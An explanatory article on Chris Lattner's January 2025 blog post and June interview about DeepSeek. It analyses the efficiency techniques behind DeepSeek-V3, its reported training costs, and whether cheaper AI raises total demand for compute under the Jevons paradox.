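# Chris Lattner on DeepSeek: efficiency, demand for computing power, and who controls it

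## Who Chris Lattner is and what he said about DeepSeek

Chris Lattner is a software engineer best known for his work on compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions for a chip. As a doctoral student he started LLVM, a shared set of compiler components that languages such as C++, Rust and Swift now depend on. At Apple he led the developer tools team and created Swift. He began it alone in 2010, working nights and weekends, and Apple released it in 2014. In 2017 he joined Google to lead the software for its TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself. He also created MLIR, a framework for building compilers for many kinds of chip. LLVM's speaker biography, *Chris Lattner*, also lists work at Tesla and SiFive. In early 2022 he co-founded Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models on chips from different manufacturers.

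On 30 January 2025 Lattner published *DeepSeek's Impact on AI*, the first post in a series on Modular's blog. DeepSeek is the Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable models had shaken the stock market three days earlier. Lattner discussed it again in June in *The Shape of Compute*, an interview for the podcast Latent Space. Outside the blog series, other posts or interviews by Lattner about DeepSeek from the first three months of 2025 are hard to find, so these two texts are the main sources for his position.

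### Chips and the software that runs them

An AI model needs computing power, or "compute", at two stages. Training uses a large body of data to set the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for training before the model goes into use, and for inference every time somebody uses it. Both run mainly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and Nvidia dominates the market for them.

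Programmers use GPUs by writing kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most use CUDA, Nvidia's free programming platform, which is about twenty years old. Reuters' *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push* (2026) says CUDA underpins Nvidia's position by tying millions of developers to its chips. PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, is one layer below CUDA and gives programmers finer control but requires more work by hand.

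Lattner saw how much CUDA mattered while he was at Google, where customers often asked whether TPUs could run any AI model out of the box. He writes in the post that they could not, because Google did not have CUDA. TPUs are still only partly compatible with PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. Lattner says Google makes up for this by spending heavily on engineers and research, which few other chipmakers could afford to do.

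### The events of January 2025

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, according to The Federal. DeepSeek released a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. Lattner recalled in June that specialists took notice then, and the rest of the world about a month later. The wider attention came with DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Varshney's article for IBM, *DeepSeek's breakthrough is a win for innovation and accessibility*, dates the release to 20 January 2025 and repeats the widely reported development cost of $5.6 million.

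On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion. That was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history and more than double the previous record, Nvidia's $279 billion loss the September before. The figures come from a market report by Carmen Reinicke, which Michael Tsai's link blog reproduced the next day in *DeepSeek* (2025). Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that AI companies would keep buying more and more of its chips, and a good model built with far less hardware put that assumption in doubt.

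Not everyone drew the same conclusion. The same blog entry quotes Jeffrey Emanuel's investment case against Nvidia. Emanuel put DeepSeek's compute cost at roughly one forty-fifth that of comparable models and thought total demand for compute might fall well below projections. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune on the day of the crash, suggested that the threat to Nvidia was smaller than many assumed. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, went further and posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!", predicting that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient and accessible; the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the post in full. The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. Microsoft was spending heavily on data centers at the time, so Nadella had good reason to hope that the paradox applied.

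### The blog post, claim by claim

Lattner's post appeared three days after the crash. It discusses DeepSeek only in the opening paragraphs and in a remark near the end, and it does not name V3 or R1, describe a technique or give a cost. Most of the post describes his own career and introduces the series, which was to explain what CUDA is, why it succeeded and why other chipmakers struggle to match it. His claims about DeepSeek are short, but they should be reported exactly because other people have based a good deal of argument on them.

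He begins by saying that DeepSeek had shown that "better hardware utilization can dramatically reduce the need for expensive GPUs." Utilization is the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work. A GPU that spends half its time waiting for data costs as much as a busy one, so software that keeps GPUs supplied with data can do the same job with fewer of them. Taken alone, his statement is close to what frightened Nvidia's shareholders.

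Lattner then writes that leading AI companies had been telling everyone else it was "hopeless to catch up" without billions of dollars to spend on infrastructure. The quotation marks are his, but he names no speaker. The phrase probably comes from a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in New Delhi in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, had asked whether an Indian startup could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," Altman replied, according to DailyAI, though he added that it was their job to try anyway. The clip was circulating again when Lattner wrote. A news story reposted at ahanova.pages.dev quotes an X user mocking it on 28 January, two days before Lattner's post.

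Altman's answer does not fully match Lattner's account. Altman spoke of competing with OpenAI and did not use the phrase "catch up". One executive's reply at one event also does not establish that the leading companies had insisted on the point for years, as Lattner says. Altman backed away from the comment a little on a return visit to India on 5 February 2025. Storyboard18 reports him saying that it had perhaps been taken out of context, and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models. That is a weaker claim than "hopeless", and DeepSeek's success undermines it much less.

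Lattner contrasts the industry's line with his own view that new ideas can produce breakthroughs in efficiency. He argues that these breakthroughs allow smaller, highly focused teams to challenge the giant companies, and may even let them compete on equal terms. He does not say how small such a team could be, or whether it could lead the field or only follow closely.

Lattner writes that DeepSeek's breakthrough "signals a coming surge in demand for AI applications," and presents this as something "we", meaning Modular, believe. He gives no figure, date or mechanism. The obvious mechanism is price, because more products can afford to make requests that cost less to serve.

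From there he moves to total cost of ownership, which is everything it costs to run a system, including the hardware, the electricity, the software and the staff. This cost has to come down if AI is to keep advancing, and Lattner gives three ways to bring it down:

- wider access to alternative hardware, which in practice means chips that Nvidia does not make
- more efficient use of the systems that companies already own
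- faster innovation in software

DeepSeek's example supports some of these items better than others. It is good evidence that using existing chips efficiently is worthwhile, and the last item overlaps heavily with that one. But DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia GPUs, so its success provides very little evidence about alternative hardware, the item closest to Modular's business.

Otherwise, he warns, one of two bottlenecks will hold back the benefits of AI. There may be too few chips, or there may be plenty of chips of many kinds that developers cannot use well because the software for them is poor. The second is the problem he had with TPUs, but across the whole industry, and he has spent his career working on it. He ends by noting that software and algorithms still drive progress and that a deep understanding of low-level hardware can unlock "10x" gains, though he does not tie that number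 to any particular DeepSeek result.

### What the June interview added

Lattner said more about DeepSeek's engineering in his later Latent Space interview, where he called the research really impressive. He mentioned a new form of attention (the part of a language model that relates each word to the others), training with less precise numbers, and figuring out little-known PTX instructions. He found the reaction more striking than the work. Commentators were amazed that DeepSeek could program at the level of PTX, but in his experience all the leading teams do this, including Modular.

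The January post can be read as a story about outsiders with a clever idea. In the interview, DeepSeek looks more like a strong laboratory that did familiar expert work very well and then published it. Lattner guessed that the company employed hundreds of people, though he stressed that he had no inside information. That would make it small next to Google but much larger than the five-person startups he mentioned elsewhere in the interview. In his view, startups that size cannot do what the trillion-dollar companies do because the software is too complicated.

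He also pointed out a weakness in DeepSeek's method. Code written at this level is "completely specific to one GPU", so a team has to throw much of it away when Nvidia releases a new generation. For example, kernels written for Nvidia's Hopper generation do not always run on its successor, Blackwell. The January post had praised low-level knowledge without mentioning that the resulting code becomes obsolete. Lattner's proposed remedy is Mojo, the programming language that Modular developed, though he said it reduces the work of moving to new hardware without eliminating it.

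He praised DeepSeek most for its openness. He estimated that the company "pulled forward progress in AI by like six months" by publishing its methods. He gave the figure off the cuff and did not explain how he reached it.

In the interview, Lattner gave some of the reasoning about demand that the post leaves out. He said that a company's training grows with its research team, while its inference grows with its customers. Modular had therefore bet on inference from the start, when most of the money was going into training. He also said that GPUs are costly for ordinary businesses because they often have to commit to three-year rentals without knowing what they will need, and Nvidia may make the hardware obsolete after one year. He said that GPUs "will only get more important" and that he hoped to see ten times as many people programming them.

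### The Jevons label

Lattner and Nadella both expected cheaper AI to bring more use of it, so readers can easily confuse their predictions. Nadella used the term "Jevons paradox" in the same week as Lattner's post. Taken strictly, the term implies that total consumption of the resource will rise. Lattner does not use it in the post or the interview. He predicted a surge in demand for AI *applications*, which could happen without a rise in the total computing power used. For example, if each request needed a tenth of the computing power it did before and people made eight times as many requests, total use would fall by a fifth.

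His other remarks do not settle which outcome he had in mind. The first line of the post, about needing fewer expensive GPUs, suggests lower demand for chips, at least for any given task. But his warning about hardware shortages and his later comment on the growing importance of GPUs suggest that he did not expect the industry as a whole to need fewer chips. A Jevons-style rebound seems compatible with what he wrote, and he would probably like the idea, but he did not claim there would be one.

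### His commercial interest

Lattner had a commercial interest in the view that AI's big problem is software that ties developers to one chipmaker, because Modular was selling an alternative to CUDA. The post closes by inviting readers to try Modular's products. The company let people use Mojo and its inference software, MAX, for free on Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors, and charged businesses per GPU for support and for tools to manage large clusters. The June interview came out the same week as a Modular announcement about running models on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs.

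*Trying to break Nvidia's lock-in* (Heath, 2026) introduced Lattner in March 2026 as the person most determined to challenge Nvidia's dominance. On 24 June, the chipmaker Qualcomm agreed to buy his startup, Modular, entirely in shares. *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that Reuters calculated the deal's value at $3.92 billion. Investors had valued Modular at $1.6 billion nine months earlier, according to *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*. The purchase closed on 29 July, when Qualcomm named Lattner executive vice president of advanced AI software and platforms (*Qualcomm Completes Acquisition of Modular*, Qualcomm, 2026). He now works for a company that competes with Nvidia in chips as well as software, though Qualcomm has said that Modular's products will continue to support other makers' hardware.

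Lattner's commercial interest doesn't make his claims about DeepSeek wrong, and some of them, such as the point that expert teams everywhere already work below CUDA, didn't particularly help his company. The interest matters most in judging his view that software is the bottleneck, though he has held that view consistently. At a Qualcomm event in Hawaii in September 2026, which An Se-jun (2026) covered for the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that the industry was investing heavily in many kinds of chip and that the biggest problem had always been the software. He had reached much the same conclusion about Google's TPUs years before Modular existed.

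## How DeepSeek cut its costs, and how far Lattner's account holds

A developer can make a model cheaper by reaching the same result with fewer calculations (algorithmic efficiency) or by getting more useful calculations out of each hour of chip time (systems efficiency). The "better hardware utilization" in Lattner's opening line is systems efficiency. DeepSeek improved that, but most of its training savings came from a model design that needs fewer calculations.

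DeepSeek published V3's design along with the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later explained how the limits of the company's hardware had shaped that design.

### Mixture of experts

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into small networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates about 37 billion per token. A typical layer works like this:

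1. A small router scores the token against 256 experts.
2. The router sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores. A ninth, shared expert processes every token.
3. The layer adds up the experts' results, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

This saves calculation but not memory, because the machines still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. Routers also tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the other experts idle. Developers usually add a penalty for this during training, but the penalty can make the model slightly worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on a simpler correction, lowering an expert's score when it was overloaded and raising it when it was underused.

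Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, takes 2,448 billion. Alibaba's Qwen, a much smaller dense model with 72 billion parameters, takes 394 billion.

### Multi-head latent attention

Attention relates each new token to the earlier ones. To do this, the model calculates a "key" for every token, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a "value", which holds the information the token contributes. It stores both in a cache to avoid calculating them again. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the GPU has to read it for each new token. Reading from memory is slow compared with calculating, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

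Multi-head latent attention makes the cache smaller. Each layer of a model has many attention "heads" working in parallel, each normally with its own keys and values. DeepSeek's model learns during training to compress the keys and values from all the heads into one short list of numbers, and it stores only that list. V3's cache uses 70 kilobytes per token, against 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token conversation needs about 7 gigabytes instead of Llama's 52, so the same GPU memory can hold many more conversations.

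Latent attention changes the model, but it improves efficiency by keeping the hardware busier. It therefore fits Lattner's phrase better than mixture of experts does, though it mainly lowers the cost of inference. The same is true of V3's multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module predicts one token further ahead and the full model checks the prediction. These predictions are right 80% to 90% of the time and make V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

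### 8-bit training

Most developers at the time trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory each number needs, and Nvidia's Hopper chips can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. The danger is rounding error. An 8-bit format has few distinct values, so if one number in a large matrix is unusually big, the scale has to expand to fit it, and different small numbers get rounded to the same value.

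DeepSeek divided matrices into blocks and gave each block its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. The blocks were strips of 128 numbers for the model's intermediate results and squares of 128 by 128 for its parameters. The parts of a Hopper chip that multiply matrices also lose precision when they add up the products, so DeepSeek regularly moved partial sums to the chip's general-purpose cores, which slowed training somewhat. In trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. Nvidia's own software already supported 8-bit training, but Zhao and colleagues say that no large open-source model had used it before V3.

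### Overlapping communication, and the role of PTX

V3's experts are spread over many machines, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections that complied with US export rules at the time. The H800's links between GPUs in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. If DeepSeek had done nothing about this, communication between machines would have taken about as long as the calculations, and the GPUs would have been idle roughly half the time.

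DeepSeek's main remedy was a scheduling method called DualPipe, which runs the calculations for one batch of data while another batch is in transit. The company also adapted the model to the network. It divided the experts into eight groups, one per machine, and had the router send each token to at most four machines. A token crosses the slow network once for each machine, then reaches the right GPUs over that machine's faster internal links.

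Moving data also takes processing power, and during training up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handled communication. DeepSeek used its hand-tuned PTX here, mainly to keep the communication code from disturbing the units doing the calculations. This was the part of the work that most amazed commentators, but its purpose was fairly narrow. It helped communication and calculation overlap smoothly, but it did not reduce the number of calculations, and DeepSeek did not abandon CUDA.

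### Which saved more: a worked example

The published figures are enough for a rough estimate, though the arithmetic here is not DeepSeek's own. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to process the token, and four to work out how the parameter should change. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

- **With 37 billion active parameters:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
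- **With all 671 billion active:** 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 18 times as many

DeepSeek counted 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, the main stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which implies 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, consistent with DeepSeek's count. Dividing the total operations by the GPU-hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each GPU, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of roughly 988 trillion. This estimate uses the six-operations rule, which leaves out some of the work of attention. Using the paper's figure of 250 billion operations per token raises the result to 386 trillion, or 39% of the peak, close to the paper's own measurement of 385 trillion.

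Simon Willison, a software developer, noticed soon after V3's release that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek had used for V3. Meta trained its model on a similar amount of text, about 15.6 trillion tokens.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion | 9.8 times |
| Total operations | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10.3 times |
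| GPU-hours (pre-training only for V3) | 2.664 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 times |
| Operations per second per GPU | 386 trillion | 344 trillion | 0.9 times |

Nearly the whole gap comes from the number of operations. DeepSeek's GPUs did only about 12% more work per second than Meta's, even though they used a faster number format. Glenn Lockwood notes in *DeepSeek R1* that Meta trained Llama 3 in 16-bit precision. DeepSeek reached only about a fifth of the H800's theoretical 8-bit peak, which is twice its 16-bit peak.

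That comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek's engineers. A sparse model is harder to run efficiently than a dense one, and they were working with slower connections. If they had not overlapped communication with calculation, training might have taken up to twice as long, but that is still a much smaller saving than the factor of ten from doing fewer operations. The factor of 18 is too generous, because a dense model would not need 671 billion parameters to match V3. Better training data may also explain part of V3's quality, and this arithmetic cannot separate its effect from that of the design.

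Lattner therefore gives hardware utilization too much credit in his main explanation, at least for training. He is closer to the truth in the next paragraph, where he credits "novel ideas". In the Latent Space interview he named more specific techniques, but not mixture of experts, which produced the largest saving.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's famous $5.576 million cost figure is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took almost all of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stage, which makes it better at following instructions, took 5,000.

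The figure leaves out salaries, data, earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the GPUs, which DeepSeek owned. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against using the cost of a final training run as a guide to what frontier models cost. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he values at around $1 billion. At that price per chip, the 2,048 GPUs in V3's cluster would have cost about $41 million, seven times the headline figure.

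Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated even the narrow cost of the training run. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* finds this implausible. The worked example also suggests that the reported cost is plausible, since DeepSeek's GPUs only had to run at an ordinary speed to finish in the time it reported. The example relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens, which is hard to check from outside, although anyone can download V3 and confirm its size.

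The $5.6 million that news reports often gave as the cost of R1 is the figure for V3. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, largely with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. DeepSeek put the cost of this step at $294,000 when Nature published the company's peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025. The total for both models is just under $6 million, with the same omissions as before. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also denied that R1's success depended on training it with rival models' output. If R1's success had depended on that, those rivals would have borne some of the real cost.

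### Lattner's own corrections

Lattner told Latent Space that all the leading teams work at the PTX level, which played down the importance of his own specialty in DeepSeek's success. The calculation above fits that view, because a rare skill at this level should have made DeepSeek's GPUs run unusually fast, and the calculation doesn't show that they did.

Lattner's guess that DeepSeek had hundreds of people also limits the post's claim about "smaller, highly focused teams". Zhao and colleagues similarly write that DeepSeek's approach helps smaller teams compete on more equal terms. But if the report about DeepSeek's chips is even roughly right, the company had far more hardware than most startups could afford. Its record is better evidence that a well-funded newcomer can catch up than that a small one can.

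The openness that Lattner praised helped other programmers. He explained that Nvidia does not properly document some of its low-level instructions, so programmers have to work them out from its sample code. DeepSeek saved other teams some of that effort by releasing its 8-bit matrix code and its communication library as open source. This was probably more useful than a secret technique nobody else could match, though a more modest achievement.

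### Was it just the ordinary trend?

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was about as cheap to train as anyone should have expected, calling DeepSeek "on-trend at best". He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's", so a model of the same quality should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost, so V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still fit the trend.

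The argument depends on numbers that outsiders cannot check. At $5.6 million, V3 beats Amodei's trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, and he declined to give an exact figure. The argument depends just as much on his quality discount, without which that threshold falls to about $22 million. Amodei says Sonnet was much better at real-world coding, but InfoQ (2025) quotes a developer, Aldo Cortesi, who found the two models level in his own practical coding tests. Amodei also had reasons to make DeepSeek look ordinary, since he ran a competitor and was defending export controls on chips. Still, he called V3 a real innovation and guessed correctly that turning it into R1 had been cheap.

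V3 looks much less ordinary when compared with Llama. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. A fourfold annual trend would predict a saving of less than half in that time, but DeepSeek used only about a tenth of the GPU-hours. This is probably because Llama was an expensive baseline. Meta had chosen a dense design, while some closed laboratories were probably already training more efficiently without publishing how. DeepSeek's gain was exceptional among models with public training costs, but perhaps not compared with the best private models.

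Lattner credited "10x" gains to low-level hardware knowledge. Amodei also thinks tenfold gains happen, but only "every once in a while", and that gains of 1.2 or 2 times are much more common. DeepSeek did save a factor of ten compared with Llama, but mainly through the design of the model. The low-level work contributed perhaps a factor of two. The strongest case for Lattner's wording is that DeepSeek's engineers needed to understand the hardware to make such a sparse model practical on H800s. For example, they had to know how fast the connections between machines were to see why the model should limit each token to four machines.

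## Whether cheaper AI reduces the demand for computing power

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the operations that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. If other developers did the same, the industry could train its models with far fewer chips, or keep its chips and do more with them. People who argued in 2025 that cheaper AI would not hurt the demand for compute were making one or more of these claims:

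- people will use AI more as it gets cheaper
- the total amount of compute in use will not fall
- total compute will rise because AI has become more efficient, and would have been lower otherwise

In his post, Lattner claimed only that people would use AI more as it got cheaper. Calling this the Jevons paradox adds the claims that total compute rises and that greater efficiency causes the rise. The claim about cause is the hardest to defend, because total compute can rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

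### Jevons's argument about coal

The economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when many people in Britain worried that the country would run out of coal. Optimists replied that rapidly improving steam engines would reduce the need for it. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a column written for the magazine IEEE Micro in April 2025, divides Jevons's answer into two steps. First, a more efficient engine makes each turn of a wheel cheaper, so factories find more uses for engines and coal use falls by less than the optimists expected. Second, demand for engines may grow so much that total coal use rises. Jevons thought this had happened in Britain. In a passage quoted in Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, he wrote that it was "a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it, and that "the very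 contrary is the truth."

Economists returned to the subject in the 1970s, when an oil crisis led governments to require more efficient cars. A more efficient machine costs less to run, so people run it more, which economists called the "rebound effect" (Michigan Public, 2025). The rebound is usually too small to produce Jevons's result, since most studies of modern energy use find that it cancels only part of the saving, according to Epoch AI. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly just reduced costs, whereas more efficient use of water has often led to higher consumption.

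Madhavi Venkatesan, an economist at Northeastern University, doubted in February 2025 that the comparison with AI worked, because Jevons was writing about a limited resource that growing demand would exhaust. Chips differ from coal in this way because factories can make more of them, but if anything that makes it easier for total use to rise.

### When a saving raises total use

Greater efficiency increases total compute use only if providers pass the savings on to customers, and customers then increase their usage enough to outweigh the compute saved on each task. Suppliers also have to be able to provide more chips and electricity. If they can't, higher demand only makes existing GPUs more expensive to rent.

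Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a developer improves efficiency by a factor of g, and demand has an elasticity of e:

1. Each request needs 1/g as much compute as before.
2. If compute is the only cost and the developer passes on the whole saving, the price also falls to 1/g of its old level.
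3. The number of requests grows by a factor of g^e.
4. Total compute is the number of requests multiplied by the compute per request, so it changes by a factor of g^e × 1/g = g^(e−1).

Total compute rises if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1. A tenfold improvement gives these results:

| Elasticity (e) | Number of requests | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
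| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Use surges in every row, as Lattner predicted. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, people make three times as many requests, but total compute falls by two-thirds. Spending changes by the same factor as compute because a GPU hour still costs the same. The Kent Clark Center thought it "at best, questionable" that demand for AI would soar enough to meet the condition, though it didn't estimate the elasticity.

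The condition is harder to meet when compute is only part of the user's cost. Suppose compute makes up half the cost of a service, and staff and software make up the rest. A tenfold efficiency gain then cuts the price by only 45%. With an elasticity of 1.5, requests grow to about 2.5 times their old number, but each needs a tenth as much compute, so total compute falls by three-quarters. The elasticity would have to be almost 4 to keep the total steady. The user's time matters too, because a lawyer who has to check every answer saves little when the answers get cheaper.

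For some heavy users, though, compute is already the main cost. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that compute for his team cost far more than its employees did. An efficiency gain that lowered such users' compute costs would lower their total costs by nearly the same proportion.

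Sellers can also keep part of the saving. In October 2026 DeepSeek said that its service for the model V4.1 Flash brought in $38 per GPU per hour at off-peak prices, according to Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*. An investor who posts as Zephyr compared this with hardware costs of $1.50 to $6 an hour and estimated a gross margin of 84% to 96%, as reported by Long Yue, in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. The true margin is probably lower. Tencent Technology's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* notes that the $38 is theoretical, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the list price, and that DeepSeek has not published its costs or the share of its traffic that customers pay for. But if Zephyr's estimate is even roughly right, DeepSeek's prices could fall a long way before they reached the cost of the hardware.

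Many people also pay a fixed monthly subscription for AI. Extra requests cost them nothing until they reach a usage limit, so making each request cheaper to serve may not change how much they use AI.

### Lattner's argument about inference

Lattner's own argument is that training grows with the research team and inference with the customer base, which doesn't depend on elasticity. He told Latent Space that once research gets into production, "suddenly it scales like crazy". He had seen this happen at Google, which he considered about five years ahead of the rest of the industry. By this reasoning, inference would grow even if the price of a request never changed, because companies would keep putting AI into more products. That is a good reason to expect total compute to rise, but it doesn't show that efficiency would cause the increase.

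OpenAI's spending fits his prediction well. Tencent Technology cites these estimates by Epoch AI from Stanford's AI Index:

| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, including training | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Inference as a share of the total | 31% | 49% |

Spending on inference grew much faster than spending on research, but research spending still doubled. In 2025 Anthropic still spent more on research ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion).

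The "customer base" part of Lattner's explanation now looks incomplete. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in September 2026 that consumers worldwide were spending $40 billion on AI, up from $12 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the share of American adults using AI rose only from 61% to 64%. Most of the growth came from existing users, who paid more for AI and did more with it, partly by letting it act for them. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, can call a model many times for a single customer. Lattner said in the interview that he had not predicted agents, or models that do more computing when answering a request, but that he wasn't surprised by them.

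Reasoning models also make his distinction between training and inference less clear. One of the podcast's hosts seems to have raised this point, and Lattner agreed. In reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, each attempt at a problem uses inference. Cheaper text generation therefore makes training cheaper too, and a research team can spend the savings on more attempts. Demand for inference can then grow among research teams as well as customers.

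### Why developers might reinvest the saving

Epoch AI argued more directly, in an essay published soon after R1 became famous, that better algorithms would increase spending on compute. One reason is the "performance effect", in which a better algorithm gets more out of any given amount of compute, so very large training runs become more worthwhile. The other is the "substitution effect", in which cheaper and better AI can replace other things businesses pay for, such as human labor, so businesses move that money to AI.

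The effect on demand depends partly on the type of improvement. Epoch AI expected V3's main innovations, including latent attention and a new way to balance load between experts, to keep working at larger scales. Laboratories that adopted them would have a reason to train bigger models than they had planned. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, mostly lets more people match capabilities that somebody else has already achieved.

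This argument is stronger than the comparison with coal. A more efficient steam engine still did the same job, whereas a laboratory that doubles its efficiency can use the saving to build a model with new abilities. Those abilities attract new customers, whom the formula above leaves out because it assumes the product stays the same.

The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold each year, while spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI argues that this flatly contradicts the idea that progress in algorithms always reduces investment. The figures rule out the simplest prediction, that spending falls whenever algorithms improve, but they can't show what investors would have spent if algorithms had improved more slowly.

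Epoch AI also describes a precedent for the opposite outcome. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes the fall to market saturation, since someone who owns a phone has little use for a second one. The same could happen with AI if models stopped improving at roughly the level of a chatbot. The main effect of halving the compute they needed would then be to halve spending on it.

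The essay predicts that AI will avoid this because it may be able to replace human workers. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of American GDP, compared with about 0.6% for all computing hardware, so spending on compute could grow a hundredfold if AI took over most work. This prediction assumes much more than Lattner does in his post.

### What happened to total compute

Forecasters disagreed in the days after the crash. The economist Nouriel Roubini said cheaper AI would "massively increase demand for AI compute", and Morgan Stanley's energy analysts also thought the Jevons paradox applied, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said DeepSeek called into question the forecasts of rising American electricity demand, Axios' *DeepSeek shakes up the energy-AI equation* (2025) reports. The Kleinman Center's *Load Growth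 Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek* went further, claiming DeepSeek had "demolished the justification" for a rapid expansion of gas-fired power.

The forecasts of rising demand soon returned. Brookings' *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase* cites an April 2025 estimate by the International Energy Agency that American data centers would use 130% more energy in 2030 than in 2024. That month, Bloomberg Intelligence predicted that AI's energy demand could quadruple by 2032, even if efficiency gains like DeepSeek's materialized.

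A year after R1, an article published by Tufts University found no slowdown in data center construction or in demand for American AI chips. The largest American cloud companies spent about $340 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, so the amount of compute probably grew faster than the spending. The people who predicted that total compute would not fall have been right so far.

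### Whether efficiency was the cause

Prices and use have moved as the Jevons paradox would predict. The consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed grew by 450%. Rogelberg cites these figures and others from the data company Silicon Data, which found that the price of a token fell by more than 90% from 2023 while spending on language models doubled in roughly half a year. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action."

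Bain's figures imply an elasticity of about 2.5, far above the threshold of 1, if all the growth was a response to the lower price. But Bain's analysts describe other causes. Companies moved to newer models instead of keeping the savings on old ones, and agents used more tokens per query as they took on harder tasks.

The conclusion depends on how much use would have grown without the price cut. If it would have grown 2.75 times anyway because the models were better, the lower price explains only the remaining doubling, and the elasticity is exactly 1. If use would have grown fourfold anyway, the elasticity is below 0.5. In that case, if the price fell because of efficiency, the industry used less compute than it would have without the efficiency gain, even though its total use rose. A better test would be a provider suddenly cutting the price of a model without changing the model, since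 any jump in use would be easier to attribute to the price.

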